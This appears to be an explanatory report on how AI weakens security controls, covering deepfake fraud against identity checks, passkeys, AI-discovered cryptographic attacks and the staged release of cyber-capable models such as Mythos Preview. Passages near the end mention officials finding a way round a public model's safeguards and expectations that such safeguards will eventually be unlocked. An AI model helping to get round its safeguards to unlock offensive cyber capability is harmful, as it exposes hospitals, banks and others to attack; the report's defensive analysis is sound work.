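Detection software that does well in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms in use, because nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 98% of its alarms would be correct. At a bank's call centre where one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, only about one alarm in 220 would be correct. The bank could use such alarms to request another check, but not to turn customers away.

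Some banks use software to recognise customers by voice. In February 2023, a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds account with a free AI-generated recording of his voice, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). The case shows that an AI-generated voice could pass the bank's check, but a single success doesn't show how often the attack works. NIST's 2025 guidelines prohibit voice comparison for logins and allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device.

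NIST wrote these rules for US federal agencies, and banks have moved more cautiously. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are working on combinations such as voice plus a PIN or a security question. A PIN helps because cloning a customer's voice doesn't reveal it. But most of the protection then comes from the PIN, and a caller posing as the bank can talk a customer into giving it away.

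### Video calls and remote document checks

Criminals using fake video to impersonate colleagues persuaded a finance executive in Hong Kong to send them $25 million, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers may also use AI-generated video in live chats to pose as executives or police officers. Paul Benda told a US Senate committee about that warning on behalf of the American Bankers Association, and said that seeing or hearing someone can no longer count as proof of identity (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026).

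These cases don't show how often such frauds fail, but they are enough to rule out a video call as the only check on a large payment. The employee can instead hang up and call the colleague back on a number the company already has. That works however good the fake is, provided the attacker doesn't also control the phone line.

In a remote identity check, a new customer typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the two faces. An attacker can hold a fake up to the camera (a presentation attack) or bypass the camera and feed a forged file into the check (an injection attack). *FIFAI II*, a workshop report from OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, warns that attackers can also use deepfakes during remote hiring to place their own people inside a company.

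NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published as SP 800-63-4, treat injected and forged media in detail. They explain that comparing faces does not prevent the attack, since a forged video made from the photo on a stolen licence will match the licence. Tests for a live person and a physically present document make the attack harder, but NIST does not consider them sufficient either. It therefore requires identity services to:

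- look for signs that the images do not come from a genuine camera, such as a virtual camera or an emulated phone;
- analyse all submitted media for traces of forgery, and document how many known fakes the software misses;
- send all data over protected channels;
- in live video sessions, train staff to notice signs such as lag or inconsistent skin tone, and make unpredictable requests, such as moving an object in front of the face.

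Looking for visible flaws and making unpredictable requests will probably become less useful for spotting fakes as synthetic video improves. Checking that the images come from a genuine device should stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on how realistic the images look. NIST requires some technical checks of this kind but only recommends that services authenticate the camera itself.

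An identity check can comply with the guidelines even if its document software accepts 10% of fraudulent documents and its test for a live person accepts just under 7% of impostors. If the two tests failed independently at those rates, about 0.7% of attackers would pass both. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success, and one who made 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. The limits describe known kinds of fakes, so a new kind could pass more often.

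NIST recommends watching how often applications arrive and whether many come from the same device, which makes repeated attempts harder. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* explains that its controls address particular attacks, such as injected video, that AI may help carry out or scale up. NIST does not treat AI as a separate threat, so the same rules apply whether a person or AI made the fake. But a fixed limit of 10% or 7% gives less protection as fakes become cheaper to make, and the identity service has to notice that itself.

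A remote document check is still useful as one layer among several. For opening an account, a digital credential signed by the government is stronger, because software can verify the signature without judging a picture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that such credentials are scarce in the United States. Banks also want clearer rules before accepting these credentials, and the US Treasury plans to issue guidance.

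### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA tries to keep automated programs out of a website by asking visitors to read distorted text or pick out certain pictures. Even before modern AI, attackers could get past it by paying people small sums to solve the puzzles, so it only ever protected sites by making attacks more expensive. General-purpose models can now read text, recognise objects and operate a web browser, which together cover most of what a CAPTCHA tests. Making the puzzles harder mainly inconveniences people, especially those with poor eyesight.

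To counter automated sign-ups, NIST recommends bot detection, network traffic analysis, confirmation codes sent to a phone or address, and biometric checks. Its advice doesn't mention puzzles such as CAPTCHAs by name. A website can keep a CAPTCHA to deter the crudest programs, but it shouldn't treat a solved one as evidence of a human visitor. A ticket seller, for instance, would do better to limit purchases per payment card, which restricts a bot and a determined person equally.

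### A login that doesn't depend on spotting a fake

Many organisations ask for a one-time code as well as a password. The code protects well against guessing. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts, which gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. But if the user types the code into a fake website, the attacker can enter it on the real site before it expires. NIST therefore doesn't count one-time codes as phishing-resistant.

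Phishing-resistant authentication leaves the judgement to the user's device. Hardware security keys work this way, and so do passkeys, which are login keys that a phone or computer stores. Suppose a nurse uses one to log in to a hospital's website:

1. At registration, the nurse's device creates two linked keys for the hospital's web address. It keeps the private key and sends the hospital the public one.
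2. At each login, the hospital sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device the address of the website it is actually connected to.
4. If the device has a key for that exact address, it asks the nurse for approval and signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The hospital checks the signature with the public key. Only the matching private key could have produced it, and the signature is useless for any later login because the next challenge will be different.

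If an AI-written email sends the nurse to a perfect copy of the website, at an address with one letter changed, the device finds no key for that address and signs nothing. Even if the attacker immediately passes the nurse a genuine challenge from the hospital, the browser still reports the fake site's address, so the attacker gets nothing that opens the account.

Better text, voices and video do not help an attacker here, because no step requires anyone to judge whether something looks real. Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the Better Identity Coalition, says in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* that deepfakes can imitate a face, a voice or an identity card, but not public-key cryptography, at least not yet. The login does depend on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one.

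### Getting around the login

The most obvious way around a strong login is account recovery, such as a help desk that replaces lost keys after a phone call. The account is then only as safe as the help desk's ability to recognise the caller's voice or judge their story. This weakness predates convincing AI voices. In the 2023 breach of the casino company MGM, which Heiding and colleagues put at $100 million, the attackers reportedly posed as an employee on a call to the IT help desk.

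AI lets attackers make many calls posing as staff who have lost their security key, so even a help desk that is rarely fooled will probably let an attacker in eventually. An organisation can reduce the number of genuine recovery calls by giving everyone a second key at the start. When staff still need a replacement, it can require them to collect it in person, or send a code to an address already on file and wait a day before activating the new key. The wait gives the real owner time to object. But a doctor locked out during a night shift can't wait a day, so a hospital also needs someone on site who can confirm who the doctor is.

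Other ways of logging in can undo the protection too. If the website still accepts a password and a one-time code, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for those instead. Many passkeys also sync between a user's devices through a cloud account, and an attacker who takes over that account may be able to copy them. NIST permits keys that can leave a device only at the lower two of its three assurance levels.

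Even a perfect login doesn't protect the session that follows. After login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a temporary secret that saves the user from logging in again on every page. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the cookie, and the attacker can then often use the account without any key. NIST accepts cookies for maintaining a session but not as a means of authentication. Shorter sessions limit the damage, and so does requiring a new signature before anyone changes a password or exports patient records. These requests interrupt staff, so it makes sense to reserve them for the actions that would do the most harm.

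A phishing-resistant login can't protect against a legitimate user whom an attacker has deceived. The finance executive in Hong Kong could have logged in with a security key and still sent the $25 million. Benda describes scammers coaching bank customers to lie to bank staff about the reason for a payment. Banks therefore also look for unusual payments, such as a large transfer to a new recipient, and contact the customer before releasing the money.

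## What happens when AI weakens an encryption standard?

A passkey protects a nurse's account only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Cryptographers measure the difficulty of such attacks in bits. A system has a security level of n bits if the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. Each extra bit doubles the number of operations, so an attack at 128 bits takes 2^64 times as many as an attack at 64 bits.

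A key can provide fewer bits of security than its length. With a well-designed cipher in which both sides share one secret key, attackers can do little better than try every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. RSA, a widely used older system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a public number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor than trying every prime, so RSA needs longer keys for the same security. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 80 bits of security for a 1024-bit RSA key, 112 for a 2048-bit key and 128 for a 3072-bit key.

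These levels hold only until someone finds a better attack. That requires new mathematics but no new hardware, and AI models have started to produce such mathematics.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team, including Leiden University researchers, designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if engineers build large enough ones. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST competition for new signature standards, but it was still a candidate and nobody had deployed it.

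Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow a faster attack, but did not know whether one could be found in HAWK's lattice. Of the two model agents that explored the idea, one dismissed it as infeasible and the other made it work. The researcher was not a lattice specialist and mostly managed the project.

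The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength roughly in half, which reduces the time needed to break it by far more than half. For example, an attacker who can perform a trillion operations a second would need about ten billion billion years to break a hypothetical scheme with 128 bits of security, but only seven months at 64 bits. HAWK's designers could have restored the original level by doubling the key size, but Anthropic points out that this would remove many of the scheme's advantages.

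For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's team confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the finding. According to Qtonic Quantum, a security vendor's newsletter, the withdrawal came 17 hours after publication, but the designers had known about the attack since June.

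### Safety margins

Anthropic's second result shows that a better attack doesn't always do damage. AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, scrambles data in repeated rounds. The 128-bit version has ten, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a loss of about 8 to 10 bits of security. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice, and the real cipher has three more rounds.

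The model made far more progress against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. If LEA's designers had stopped at 13 rounds to save power, every device that uses it would now be insecure. The 11 extra rounds still protect LEA, but that margin looks less generous than it once did.

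### Two factoring records

Cryptographers measure progress in breaking RSA by factoring public challenge numbers. Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2020 record, explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need regular records to update their recommended key sizes. The 2020 record was for factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit number. The computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core and was spread over tens of thousands of machines.

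Engineers factored two larger numbers in September 2026, both with help from AI. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 (862 bits) with code that Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and tune. The work took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor and cost about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), which summarises Lu's technical write-up. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 (896 bits) with help from Claude, using up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

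The AI agents helped Lu make the best known attack on RSA cheaper to run, but they did not change its algorithm, which was already known. Lu estimates that sieving, the longest stage, now costs about a tenth as much as before.

Factoring a 2048-bit key with this method is still far too expensive. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security level of RSA-260 at 74 bits. A 2048-bit key has a security level of 112 bits, so factoring it takes about 2^38 times as much work. At Lu's prices that would cost more than $100 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output. A tenfold cost reduction offsets only about three bits, so engineers would need more than eleven further reductions of that size to factor a 2048-bit key for $414,000. A new algorithm could bring the cost down sooner, but the two records are no evidence about whether one exists.

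Attackers may be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. In an attack published around the start of October, they first have a device perform a vast number of RSA operations on numbers they choose. Against a 2048-bit key, the attack lowers the security level from 112 bits to about 90. It works only on devices that accept raw numbers without padding, the fixed formatting that ordinary signatures add, so it doesn't threaten most uses of RSA. The researchers wrote all the code without AI, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). One of them, Heninger, thought AI and graphics chips would almost certainly make the attack cheaper.

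In November, Google DeepMind's agents improved the best known attack on 1024-bit RSA keys by a factor of 1,600. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the attack can defeat padding if the attacker controls at least about half of the data block being signed. Keys of that size are already retired, and the finding does not threaten keys of 2048 bits or more. An assessor should still record how each system uses RSA, as well as its key lengths, because the same key can have different security levels depending on how it is used.

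### How cryptographers replace an algorithm

Cryptographers expect algorithms to fail and have developed ways to replace them. Public competitions let them attack a design before anyone depends on it. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, in 2024 after an eight-year process, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Switches to ML-KEM for Post-Quantum Cryptography Defense* (2024). One candidate in that process, SIKE, turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. HAWK also failed as a candidate, when failure does the least harm.

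Governments also set retirement dates for algorithms that still work. US agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys by the end of 2030, and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives 2035 as the target for the rest.

Encryption has an earlier deadline than signatures because attackers can record encrypted data today and read it once they can break the algorithm. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for x years, will switch algorithms in y years, and attackers will break the old one in z years. Records sent just before the switch are exposed for x + y − z years. If x is 20, y is 5 and z is 15, they are exposed for ten years. Unlike a late patch, a late switch does nothing for data that attackers have already copied. Attackers can forge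 signatures only after they break the signature scheme, so a hospital that replaces the scheme before then avoids forgeries.

Cryptographic agility means being able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the systems that use it. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler proposes measuring it by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change. An organisation can gain time by using a hybrid, which combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Chrome, for example, combines an older elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, one of the 2024 standards.

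The new standards may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model found the attack. At the key sizes in use, it needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, advised organisations to continue the switch, choose the highest security level each application supports and combine methods, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

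### When the standard is already in use

HAWK's designers could withdraw it overnight because nobody had to change any equipment, so its withdrawal is a poor guide to how quickly the world could abandon an algorithm it depends on. A better test began in December 2026 with P-256, an elliptic curve used in website certificates, the signed files that prove a browser has reached the real site. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that a little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. The curve was still that common even though the NSA had dropped it from its recommendations in 2015.

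On 2 December, the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries that affect encryption now in use. It did not identify the algorithms. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other agencies also said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Several cryptographers suspected that P-256 was affected. Two days later, Google announced that Chrome would show a full-page warning for sites with P-256 certificates after 15 March, and Mozilla said it was also moving away from them but gave no date.

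Nobody has publicly stated a new security level for P-256, which was previously put at about 128 bits. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum published an algorithm in late October that attacks a curve of b bits in about 2^(c × b / (log b)^¼) operations, where c is an unknown constant. For P-256, b is 256 and its base-2 logarithm is 8. If c is 1, the attack needs about 2^152 operations and is slower than the old one. If c is 0.5, it needs about 2^76, and the curve has lost 52 bits of security. The new attack is faster than the old one on large enough curves, but an assessor can't tell from the formula whether P-256 is large enough.

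A hospital that hears about P-256 first has to find out where it uses the curve. The answer might look like this:

| Where the hospital uses P-256 | What an attacker who broke it could do | How the hospital replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the appointment website | Impersonate the site | New type of key at the next renewal |
| Staff passkeys and security keys | Log in as a member of staff | Everyone registers again, some with a new device |
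| Encrypted link to an outside laboratory | Read test results, including recorded ones | Both sides update their software |
| Check on software updates for infusion pumps | Install altered software | Possibly new pumps |

Replacing a website's own key is the easy part. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, is cutting their standard lifetime from 90 days to 64 in 2027 and 45 in 2028, according to Techzine's *Let's Encrypt drastically shortens certificate lifespans*. Google gave site owners 101 days, so every 90-day certificate will come up for renewal at least once before the warnings start. Renewal helps only if someone also changes the setting that selects the type of key. More than 60 companies that issue certificates use the P-256 curve, and they have to replace their own keys as well.

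Hardware takes much longer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's advice to prioritize the signatures that protect a device's built-in software, because owners may be unable to update them after purchase. The makers of YubiKey security keys made the keys' built-in software unchangeable to keep attackers from tampering with it. In 2024, a researcher found a flaw in the chips of older models, 14 years after it first appeared, and owners could remove it only by buying new keys. Many owners could reasonably wait to do so because exploiting the flaw required special equipment and physical possession of the key, but waiting would not be reasonable if a break in the algorithm itself worked from a distance.

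Many applications also include their own copy of the cryptographic code, so the hospital depends on dozens of suppliers to make the change. For systems it can't fix immediately, the NSA recommends isolation and monitoring, which leaves the hospital relying on ordinary network defences that AI attackers are also testing.

### Could patching and identity checks work the same way?

Reassessing HAWK took weeks at most, largely because its designers had published a number that an attack could disprove. Anthropic released code for the attack, so other cryptographers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Checking takes much longer when nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview found its AES result in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

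Organisations could copy cryptographers' habit of stating the best known attack in numbers. A company with a 30-day patching deadline could record beside it the shortest time in which anyone has publicly turned a patch into a working exploit. For Firefox, that time is now less than an hour. Cryptographers count the best known attack whether or not criminals use it, and by that rule the 30-day deadline has already failed. The rule would be too strict if applied to every patch, but it suits internet-facing systems.

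Cryptography's safety margins are harder to copy in other security controls because they take unusually few resources to add. A somewhat longer key makes the attacker's work a million times harder and adds only a little computing time for the defender. A company that halves its patching deadline needs more staff or automation, or has to accept more faulty updates, and its margin improves by a factor of two at best. A bank that identifies customers by voice can't make their voices harder to imitate.

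Planned retirement would suit identity checks better than waiting for a wave of fraud. A bank could announce today that it will stop accepting a voice as proof of identity on a fixed date, and give customers passkeys in the meantime. It could also publish its check as an open challenge, as RSA's inventors did with their numbers, and pay anyone who gets a cloned voice past it. If nobody succeeded, the bank would learn less than cryptographers learn from an unbroken cipher, because a voice check also depends on microphones, phone lines and staff fatigue, which vary from call to call.

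## Who learns of a new capability first, and how does the news reach defenders?

A hospital has no reason to reconsider its patching deadline or help-desk rules until someone warns it that attackers have improved. The developer of an AI model normally learns of a new capability first, from internal tests. In principle, the news then goes to government evaluators and selected partners, then to national security agencies and industry regulators, and finally to everyone else.

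### Mythos Preview, from announcement to new rules

The first official warning about Claude Mythos Preview came before any independent test results. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and immediately gave selected partners access. Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance for organisations of all sizes, apparently the first that any national agency issued in response. ASD advised them to adopt a "patch every day mentality", to consider installing all patches regardless of severity, and to reconsider how long they test patches before installing them. ASD relied on Anthropic's own account of what the model could do.

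The UK's AISI had results by 15 April, when two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats*. They passed on AISI's estimate that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and free alerts from the UK's NCSC. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its own warning, *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the same day.

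AISI's findings changed as officials passed them on. Kendall and Jarvis described Mythos Preview as "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed. Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. ASD came closest to what AISI had published in an update on 30 April, which said the model was not dramatically better at individual tasks but was the first to link them into a complete intrusion. Of the three, only ASD mentioned that the test network had no active defenders.

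New Zealand's NCSC gave leaders questions to ask their security staff, such as how they would manage if they had to patch more often. In Australia, APRA (2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to all of them at the end of April. ASIC, which regulates companies and markets, then sent financial firms its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Step |
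|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model; partners get access |
| 9 April | 2 | ASD's first guidance |
| 15 April | 8 | UK ministers' letter; Singapore's advisory |
| 21 April | 14 | Ofcom's letter to essential services |
| 23 April | 16 | New Zealand's guidance |
| 30 April | 23 | ASD's update; APRA's letter |
| 8 May | 31 | ASIC's letter |
| 2 June | 56 | US executive order on AI and security |
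| 10 June | 64 | CISA's new patching deadlines |
| 7 December | 244 | Federal agencies must meet those deadlines |

The warnings went out within a month, but a binding change to a control took eight months to come into force. CISA may have planned its directive before April, because attackers' use of AI was only one of the reasons it gave. By December, Anthropic had released three newer Mythos models.

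### What published tests leave out

AISI's April report is more useful to defenders than most because it includes the number of attempts, the token limit, the defences that were missing and a test network that the model failed to take over. It does not include the financial cost.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost between about $8,300 and $42,000. The earlier estimate of less than $800 per success was based on the much lower average price of a newer OpenAI model.

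An expert's 20 hours on the same attack would cost about $5,000, so at list prices the expert was cheaper than the agent. But agents constantly reread the same text, and discounts for repeated text could have made the agent cheaper. A small company that relies on not being worth the cost of an attack needed to know which was cheaper in April, and couldn't work it out from the report. By November, the starting price for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was $8 and $40, about two-thirds less.

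AISI's report also omits how long each attempt took, which matters for response plans, and what stopped the seven attempts that fell short. Evaluators have some reason to be careful about publishing what stopped an attempt, because attackers could study those obstacles. Cost and duration are safer to publish, since attackers with access to a model can measure both themselves.

Developers' summaries tend to give less detail. On Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the model scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-step attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. Anthropic describes the test methods in a separate document. A defender who sees only the scores can tell that Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1, but not which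 control it threatens.

### Who gets access early

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets defenders use its strongest models before others can. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

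Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The project's 200 or so members were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

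OpenAI chose a different approach. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, mainly changes what a model will agree to do for a verified user. By 14 April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Level | Users | What the model will do |
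|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, with stricter checks | Authorised penetration testing and similar work |

OpenAI intended the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. Individuals using the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins since June.

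Anthropic has since moved towards the same design. Its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. The public therefore already has access to a model with the capability, and its use is restricted only while the safeguards work.

### What the June order makes voluntary

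President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June was meant to let the US government examine a new model before most of the developer's partners could. The order makes this early access voluntary for developers, but news reports have described the arrangement in conflicting ways. National Law Review, for example, called early access a requirement.

Section 3(b) has agencies design a framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things:

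- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

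The agencies, by contrast, had to develop a classified process within 60 days for testing models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for a covered model. The director of the NSA decides which models meet it. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this provision doesn't mention the organisations that have to defend themselves.

Those organisations should get help in other forms. The order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A Treasury-led clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. A community bank could therefore receive an urgent patch without learning which new capability made it urgent. It would fix the flaw but have no reason to shorten its deadline for patching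 the next one.

Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so what outsiders know of the dispute comes mostly from Anthropic.

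Any defender who depended on the models lost them overnight. Six weeks earlier, APRA had told its firms that they needed credible fallbacks wherever AI supported critical operations. Anthropic later restored access, starting with a set of US organisations.

The order doesn't compel companies, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could become expectations that developers can't easily ignore.

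The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether allied governments could qualify. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the framework seems to cover closed models but not open-weight ones. If so, the government's formal review misses the models that attackers can use with the least supervision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September.

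### Does restricted release help defenders?

Defenders can benefit from a restricted model without using it, because someone else may use it to fix the software they rely on. Firefox users, for example, only had to update their browser to get the fixes for the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

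The benefit is smaller for anyone who uses less common software. A clinic may buy its records system from a regional supplier with a few hundred customers, and that supplier is unlikely to qualify for a programme that favours software that millions of people depend on. Early access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, could adapt their security products to the new model before smaller competitors.

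A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for wider access. It said that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers objective criteria such as identity checks, which it can increasingly automate. The company was responding to a competitor's programme, but its argument holds regardless, because a small hospital can prove its identity more easily than it can prove that it matters to 100 million people.

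The US framework drew similar complaints. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would move towards closed models that appeared to have government approval. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

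Wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. With 50 independent organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39%. With 200, it is 87%. This risk explains why Anthropic and OpenAI attach security conditions to access. Attackers may also get round the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic doesn't think any developer can currently prevent this completely, and expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

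### How long the head start lasts

A restricted release is useful only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and it did nearly as well on AISI's simulated company network, though it had safeguards of its own. Open-weight models matter more to defenders because users can remove the safeguards and no company can see how they use the models.

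AISI's figure of four to seven months is still the best available for how far open models lag in cyber skills. Counting from 7 April, that would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and that they could release them without safeguards.

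ASD was less optimistic, concluding at the end of April that defenders could no longer safely assume a lag of "many months", because researchers had used cheap open models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. But it gave no measurement of the lag, and Mythos Preview stood out mainly for exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

In July, ASD advised that mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models when used with a good harness, the software around a model that plans its work, runs its tools and checks its results. Several harnesses are free to download. An attacker with an older model and a better harness may therefore catch up sooner than one would expect from comparing models alone.

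Even a lag of several months leaves defenders little time. The typical organisation takes 43 days to fully fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue. If other flaws take as long and open models need 120 days to catch up, software makers have 77 days to find a flaw, check it and publish a patch. With a lag of 210 days, they have 167. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, so defenders lose part of their head start while findings wait in a queue.

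The head start also ends unevenly. When open models reach the level of Mythos Preview, its former partners will be using a better model, while companies outside the programmes will face attacks at that level with whatever defences they can buy.

### Regulators and small organisations

Financial regulators can put more pressure on firms than a security agency can. APRA threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. In late 2025, before Mythos Preview, its review of a sample of large banks, insurers and pension funds had already found that their timelines for patching and fixing settings did not consistently keep up with the faster threat.

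Six of the twelve steps in ASIC's letter repeat ASD's recommendations of 30 April almost word for word, which shows how closely a sector regulator may depend on the national agency for technical advice. ASIC added points of its own, including a review of the difficulties daily patching may cause. It asked firms to discuss the letter at board level and cited its court case against FIIG Securities, which had to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures.

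Neither regulator specified how many days firms have to patch. This allows for differences between firms, but a financial adviser with five staff may not know whether "promptly" means tomorrow or next month.

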